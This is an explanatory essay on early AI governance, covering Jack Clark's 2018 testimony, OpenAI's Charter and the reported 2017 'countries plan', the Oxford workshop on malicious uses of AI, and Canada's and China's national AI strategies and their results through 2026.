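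In 2017 Clark spoke about the military and civilian uses of AI at an event held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to a biography on the U.S. House of Representatives website. He took part in a study of AI by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. He also helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford-based project that tracks progress in AI. According to its 2017 report, the number of American jobs requiring AI skills advertised on the site Indeed had grown 4.5-fold since 2013.

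In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, prepared for a House subcommittee in April 2018, Clark (2018) explained the purpose of this measurement. He argued that what AI can do determines both its dangers and its benefits, so officials who do not know how fast it is improving will make bad policy. At the time, companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, and nobody had good figures on where governments and businesses were using AI. He suggested having a federal agency measure AI, and perhaps reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995.

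He was cautious about regulation. He thought traditional controls did not seem to apply to AI, because it was software that spread easily and ran on standard hardware. He also thought researchers and officials should first agree on ethical norms, which could later become templates for law. His point about hardware has held up poorly, since Amodei's call in 2026 for tighter controls on chips makes sense only if the hardware for the most powerful AI is scarce enough to control.

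OpenAI hired Page Hedley as its policy and ethics adviser in the fall of 2017. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an account of that period, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. According to the Journal, the new adviser, whom it did not name, told OpenAI's leaders that a non-profit lab could coordinate the other AI companies. The adviser said the lab could later bring them together with the US government, possibly creating something like an international regime for advanced AI. This was close to what Dafoe's team was studying in Oxford.

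OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. The lab said the Charter reflected a strategy it had refined over the previous two years, so some of the thinking dates from 2017, though outsiders can't tell which parts. The Journal reported that Amodei, then a senior researcher at the lab, contributed more to the Charter than co-founder Greg Brockman did.

The Charter's best-known promise responds to OpenAI's concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

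This commitment was much more specific than the Asilomar principle on races, because it bound a named developer and gave an example of when the duty would begin. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, so it would be competing in the race it wanted to avoid. By 2026 the obvious candidate for its help was Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. The Journal described the two companies as racing to sell shares to the public.

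### The "countries plan"

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarized its main findings that day. Part of the investigation concerns an idea that people at OpenAI discussed in 2017 and called the "countries plan".

OpenAI has said it realized early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, The New Yorker reported that Hedley presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, and that Brockman then proposed the reverse. Under his proposal, OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

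Landymore reports Hedley's version in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. Hedley recalled that nobody disputed the premise that they were discussing perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented and asking "what if we sold it to Putin?" Clark described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma, in which parties acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Every country would need to fund OpenAI, because staying out would be dangerous if the others paid. According to The New Yorker, executives liked the plan but dropped it after employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman gave more weight to possible resignations than to the risk of a war between great powers.

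OpenAI called this characterization "ridiculous". It said nobody took such a plan seriously, and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate.

The Wall Street Journal's account, published a few weeks earlier, supports part of each version. Its reporters also wrote that Brockman wanted to sell AGI to governments and saw this as a way to raise funds. But he named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council as the buyers, and his reason was to avoid destabilizing the world order, since none of the five could use the technology to dominate the others if they all had it. According to the Journal, people at OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, while Landymore wrote that it lasted for months. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

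It is therefore very likely that Brockman proposed selling AGI to rival powers and that some colleagues were appalled. OpenAI did not deny in its statement that a discussion took place. It is less clear whether he wanted a bidding war or a balance of power, but the difference may have mattered little in practice because Clark's objection applies to both. It is harder to establish how serious the plan became. The New Yorker said it had reviewed documents from the time, which are stronger evidence than memory. But Clark and Amodei now work for a competitor, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the discussion sound casual.

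Landymore also reports, from the same investigation, that from 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge state project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Altman gave no clear source, and one official who looked into the claim concluded it was a sales pitch. If that is correct, OpenAI was already using the fear of a race to seek government money while its policy staff were trying to prevent one.

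### The workshop on malicious use

The two teams worked together on the misuse of AI. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Brundage and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Clark and Amodei of OpenAI attended, along with Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel.

According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the workshop's first day began with expert talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on neglected risks. Small groups then discussed how attackers might use AI, and afterwards how to defend against them. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defenses seemed useful and practical, and this vote guided the writing of the report. The organizers sent a draft to all attendees and to other specialists, and published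 the final version in February 2018, a year after the workshop. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, pointed out that the report had 26 authors from 14 institutions. Three of the 26 were at OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and to make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. Their standard example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. Spear phishing works better than mass email but takes far more labor, which AI could supply. They also discussed faked videos, automated propaganda and drones that attack without a pilot.

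They made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take seriously that others could use their work to do harm, let this influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful use.
- The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, above all computer security.
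- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

These are about as general as the Asilomar principles. The list of topics for further research was more concrete. It included "red teaming", in which an organization has experts attack its own systems to find weak points, and assessing risks before publishing sensitive work. It also included central access licensing, which lets customers use a system without getting a copy of it. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell access to their best models this way. Brundage and colleagues were wary of export controls because governments had tried them on cryptography with poor results.

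The workshop had two obvious gaps. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". The first big publication from these teams therefore did not deal with the danger that Dafoe had put at the center of his talks. Also, none of the 36 participants they list had a government affiliation, although their first recommendation was for policymakers. In his testimony of April 2018, Clark offered to help run a workshop in Washington to find out which malicious uses worried people there.

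## What did the first national AI strategies commit Canada and China to?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for AI in its own country, and in 2017 these strategies mostly aimed to expand AI. Canada's, announced in March, was essentially a fund for university research. China's followed in July and covered industry, schools, policing, defense and many other areas. It also included a timetable for regulating AI, which attracted less notice than its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

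### Canada's C$125 million for researchers

Canada's strategy began as a few paragraphs in the federal budget of 22 March 2017, which proposed C$125 million (about US$94 million) for "research and talent" (Government of Canada, 2017). Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had helped develop deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Foreign companies were eager to hire the people they trained, and the government wanted those people to stay. The government gave the money to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit that had supported both men's work.

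That November, Bawagan (2017), writing for CIFAR, listed four components:

- support for three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto
- research chairs for scientists at those institutes
- a national program to help researchers work together
- a program on AI and society, to study social, economic and philosophical questions.

About 69% of the money, or C$86.5 million, went to the chairs, according to an evaluation by ISED (2022), the federal department responsible for innovation and science. An institute nominates a researcher for each five-year chair, and CIFAR approves the choice. At the one institute whose spending the department examined, 42% of the chair money went to graduate students and 40% to topping up the chairholders' salaries.

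CIFAR passed 93% of the funding to the institutes and kept 7% for administration, coordination and the program on AI and society. If it kept the same share of the full C$125 million, it had less than C$9 million for all three.

The budget proposed no regulator and no rules for AI developers. CIFAR expected its chairs to advise policymakers, but set a target of only five consultations by March 2023. The chairs had held 118 by March 2021, so the strategy probably influenced policy more than its designers had planned.

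Canada's C$125 million was about nine times what Farquhar expected the whole AI safety field to spend in 2017, though Canada would spread it over five years. It was small for a federal budget item, since the same document offered up to C$950 million for industrial "superclusters". The government booked the entire sum to a fiscal year that had nine days left, but ISED counted only C$66.1 million in payments to CIFAR by 2021.

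### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" on 20 July 2017. Four specialists translated it within two weeks, and their version is in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan has three stages:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
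|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, norms and policy systems, and the ability to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

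Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at FHI's governance center, explained in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018) that these numbers refer to gross output, which includes sales to other businesses as well as to final customers. Gross output is therefore larger than an industry's contribution to national income. One market research firm put China's AI industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so meeting the first target meant growing tenfold in three years. The 2025 target for the core industry, about US$60 billion at the exchange rate of the time, was nearly half the highest forecast for the world market in 2025.

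Ding also found the line between "core" and "related" industries unclear. An earlier Chinese plan counted deep learning research, chips and computer vision as core, and put smart cars and robots in other categories. A ministry could therefore reach a target partly by counting more companies.

### Rules on a timetable

The State Council also wanted officials to work out who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI causes harm, and to set up a system for tracing who was accountable. They would begin with self-driving cars and service robots, because these were closest to wide use. Developers would get an ethical code. The government would prepare for AI emergencies, supervise both the design and use of AI systems, and build a platform for testing and certifying them. China would also take part in the global governance of AI and study shared problems such as "robot alienation", which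 seems to mean robots turning against human purposes.

This commitment was more practical than anything agreed at Asilomar, because it had dates and named the officials who would coordinate the work. But the State Council wanted these laws largely to speed up AI. Rules for self-driving cars, for example, would lay a legal foundation for "the rapid application of new technology".

"Safety" also has a broader meaning here than in most English-language writing on AI. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so an *anquan* assessment might test whether a car fails to brake or whether a chatbot embarrasses the government. Some of the control the plan describes is control over people. It calls for AI that can detect changes in group psychology to maintain social stability, and for AI that supports police surveillance and military command.

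### A signal more than a budget

The State Council set no budget for the plan. It told officials to use existing funds and laboratories, attract private capital and let the market play the dominant role in allocating resources. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would oversee the plan, and officials would divide it into tasks, assign each to particular bodies and check progress every year.

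For the rest, the plan relied on ministries, cities and companies to respond to the national priority it had set. A ministry can use such a priority to claim staff and funding. City officials who set up an AI fund know that Beijing will approve, and local companies know that they can propose projects to the fund.

In December 2017 China's industry ministry issued its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, which is in DigiChina's *Translation*. According to Ding, the ministry had called in 30 leading companies to help choose the indicators. Ministries competed for control. A 2016 plan had put four agencies in charge of promoting the AI industry, but the State Council placed the new office under one of them. By the time the office opened, 15 government bodies were involved in the work.

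The city of Tianjin announced a US$5 billion AI fund a month before China's plan came out. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Nobody can therefore tell how many Chinese AI projects would have gone ahead without the plan, whereas an auditor can trace Canada's C$125 million to particular researchers.

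### Was Canada's strategy the first?

Canada's strategy was the world's first national AI strategy only on a narrow definition of the term, although CIFAR describes it as the first and ISED's evaluators agreed.

The Obama administration published a report on AI policy and a strategic plan for federal AI research in October 2016, five months before Canada's budget. In May 2016, four of China's central agencies had already issued a three-year program to build an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan (translated by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). Japan released its AI technology strategy at the end of March 2017, about a week after the Canadian budget.

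Canada was probably the first country to announce a program called a national AI strategy and give it new, dedicated funding. The American documents set priorities without a dedicated budget, and China's 2016 program was part of a wider internet policy. But Canada had announced funding more than a finished strategy, and in November CIFAR was still bringing in Elissa Strome to help carry it out. Chinese scholars quoted by Ding wrote that their country had followed "the United States and Canada", which is fair if China's 2016 program is not counted.

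Singapore launched a national AI program in May 2017. In October, the United Arab Emirates announced an AI strategy and Britain published a review of how to grow its AI industry. By January 2020, 27 countries and the European Union had AI strategies.

### Did China's plan start a race?

In the plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. It also wanted closer links between civilian and military research, so that advances in one would quickly reach the other.

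Ding wrote his report, with comments from most of Dafoe's team, partly to correct this impression. He argued against four common beliefs about China:

- **That the plan was the starting point.** Much of it came from older policies, including a science and technology plan from 2006 that also relied on state-backed "megaprojects" and home-grown innovation.
- **That Beijing controlled everything.** Ministries, cities, companies and laboratories were all pursuing their own interests.
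- **That China was winning.** Ding built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, based on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33.
- **That nobody in China discussed AI ethics or safety.** A book from the technology company Tencent's research institute examined the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations". Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

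The index is the weakest part of the report. Ding called it a first estimate and warned that its proxy measures were limited. He also considered the objection that China's lead in data might matter more than everything else, and found that China would draw level only if data had more than four times the weight of each other factor.

Ding's evidence on the plan's origins is stronger. Two professors who advised on the plan described the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 as a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Other analysts had noticed similarities between the plan and the Obama administration's reports. Ding thought China might be treating AI as a contest with the United States, but also that the US government might be able to influence Chinese policy by example. He admitted that American observers may be too quick to assume that China reacts to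 events as they would.

The State Council's plan is better described as industrial policy. Its industry targets do not create the kind of race that worried Dafoe, because a Chinese company's sales do not stop an American lab from building anything. None of the plan's dated targets is for AGI. The State Council also invited foreign companies to open research centers in China, and Ding judged economic benefit to be the main immediate motive.

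The military passages fit this reading less well, because one country's advantage in weapons puts others at a disadvantage. The way people abroad interpreted the plan could also feed a race. The Chinese AGI project that Altman reportedly described to US officials was very different from the program the State Council published. The case for calling the relationship a race is much stronger from October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The State Council had listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017.

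### What Canada got for its money

The first phase of Canada's strategy achieved its aims. CIFAR named its first 29 chairs in December 2018 and planned to appoint 50 (Mann, 2018, *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*). By March 2021 there were 105, of whom 55 were new recruits and 50 were researchers whom Canada wanted to keep. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers supervised at the institutes rose from 504 to 1,431 in three years. ISED's evaluators credited the strategy with drawing talent to Canada, but warned that many of their interviewees ran the program or received money from it.

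Canada's later funding rounds were larger and aimed more at business. The government added C$443.8 million over ten years in 2021 and C$174 million in 2024, according to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Only C$8.6 million of the 2021 money, about 2%, was for technical standards, the part closest to governance.

The results of this second phase were mixed. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) counted 129 chairs in 2023–24, but a project to give researchers more computing power ran one to two years late. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% by 2022, when it ranked sixth. Canada had continued to add researchers, but other countries had added them faster. Funding professors had produced a strong research community, but it hadn't persuaded many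 businesses to use that community's work. Only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, which ranked Canada 28th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

In June 2026 the Canadian government replaced the strategy with "AI for All", which includes more than C$2.3 billion in new spending, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). The number of chairs will rise from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from just over 12%.

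Canada's plan now includes regulation. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the government will strengthen privacy law, introduce online safety rules that cover chatbots and expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute's capacity to evaluate models. An earlier bill to regulate AI, from 2022, lapsed in January 2025 before Parliament passed it.

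### How China did against its 2025 targets

Officials at the industry ministry put China's core AI industry at about 500 billion yuan in 2023, already above the 2025 target of 400 billion. The loose definition that Ding pointed out makes this less impressive than it sounds, but growth from roughly 15 billion yuan in 2017 is too large for the definition alone to explain.

China also met its goal of reaching a world-leading level in some technologies. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and let anyone download it. But a hedge fund funded DeepSeek, so the lab's success is poor evidence that state planning works, although it may have benefited from the engineers and the market that the plan encouraged.

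China largely kept to its timetable for AI law. A government committee issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) took effect in August 2023. By the end of 2025 China had no single general AI law, but the State Council had asked only for an initial system of rules by then. Canada had set no such target and had no law specific to AI.

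China has also introduced safety assessments. Under its 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Such services must uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns whether a model produces forbidden content. Much less of it concerns whether a very capable system would stay under human control, the question the Oxford researchers focused on.
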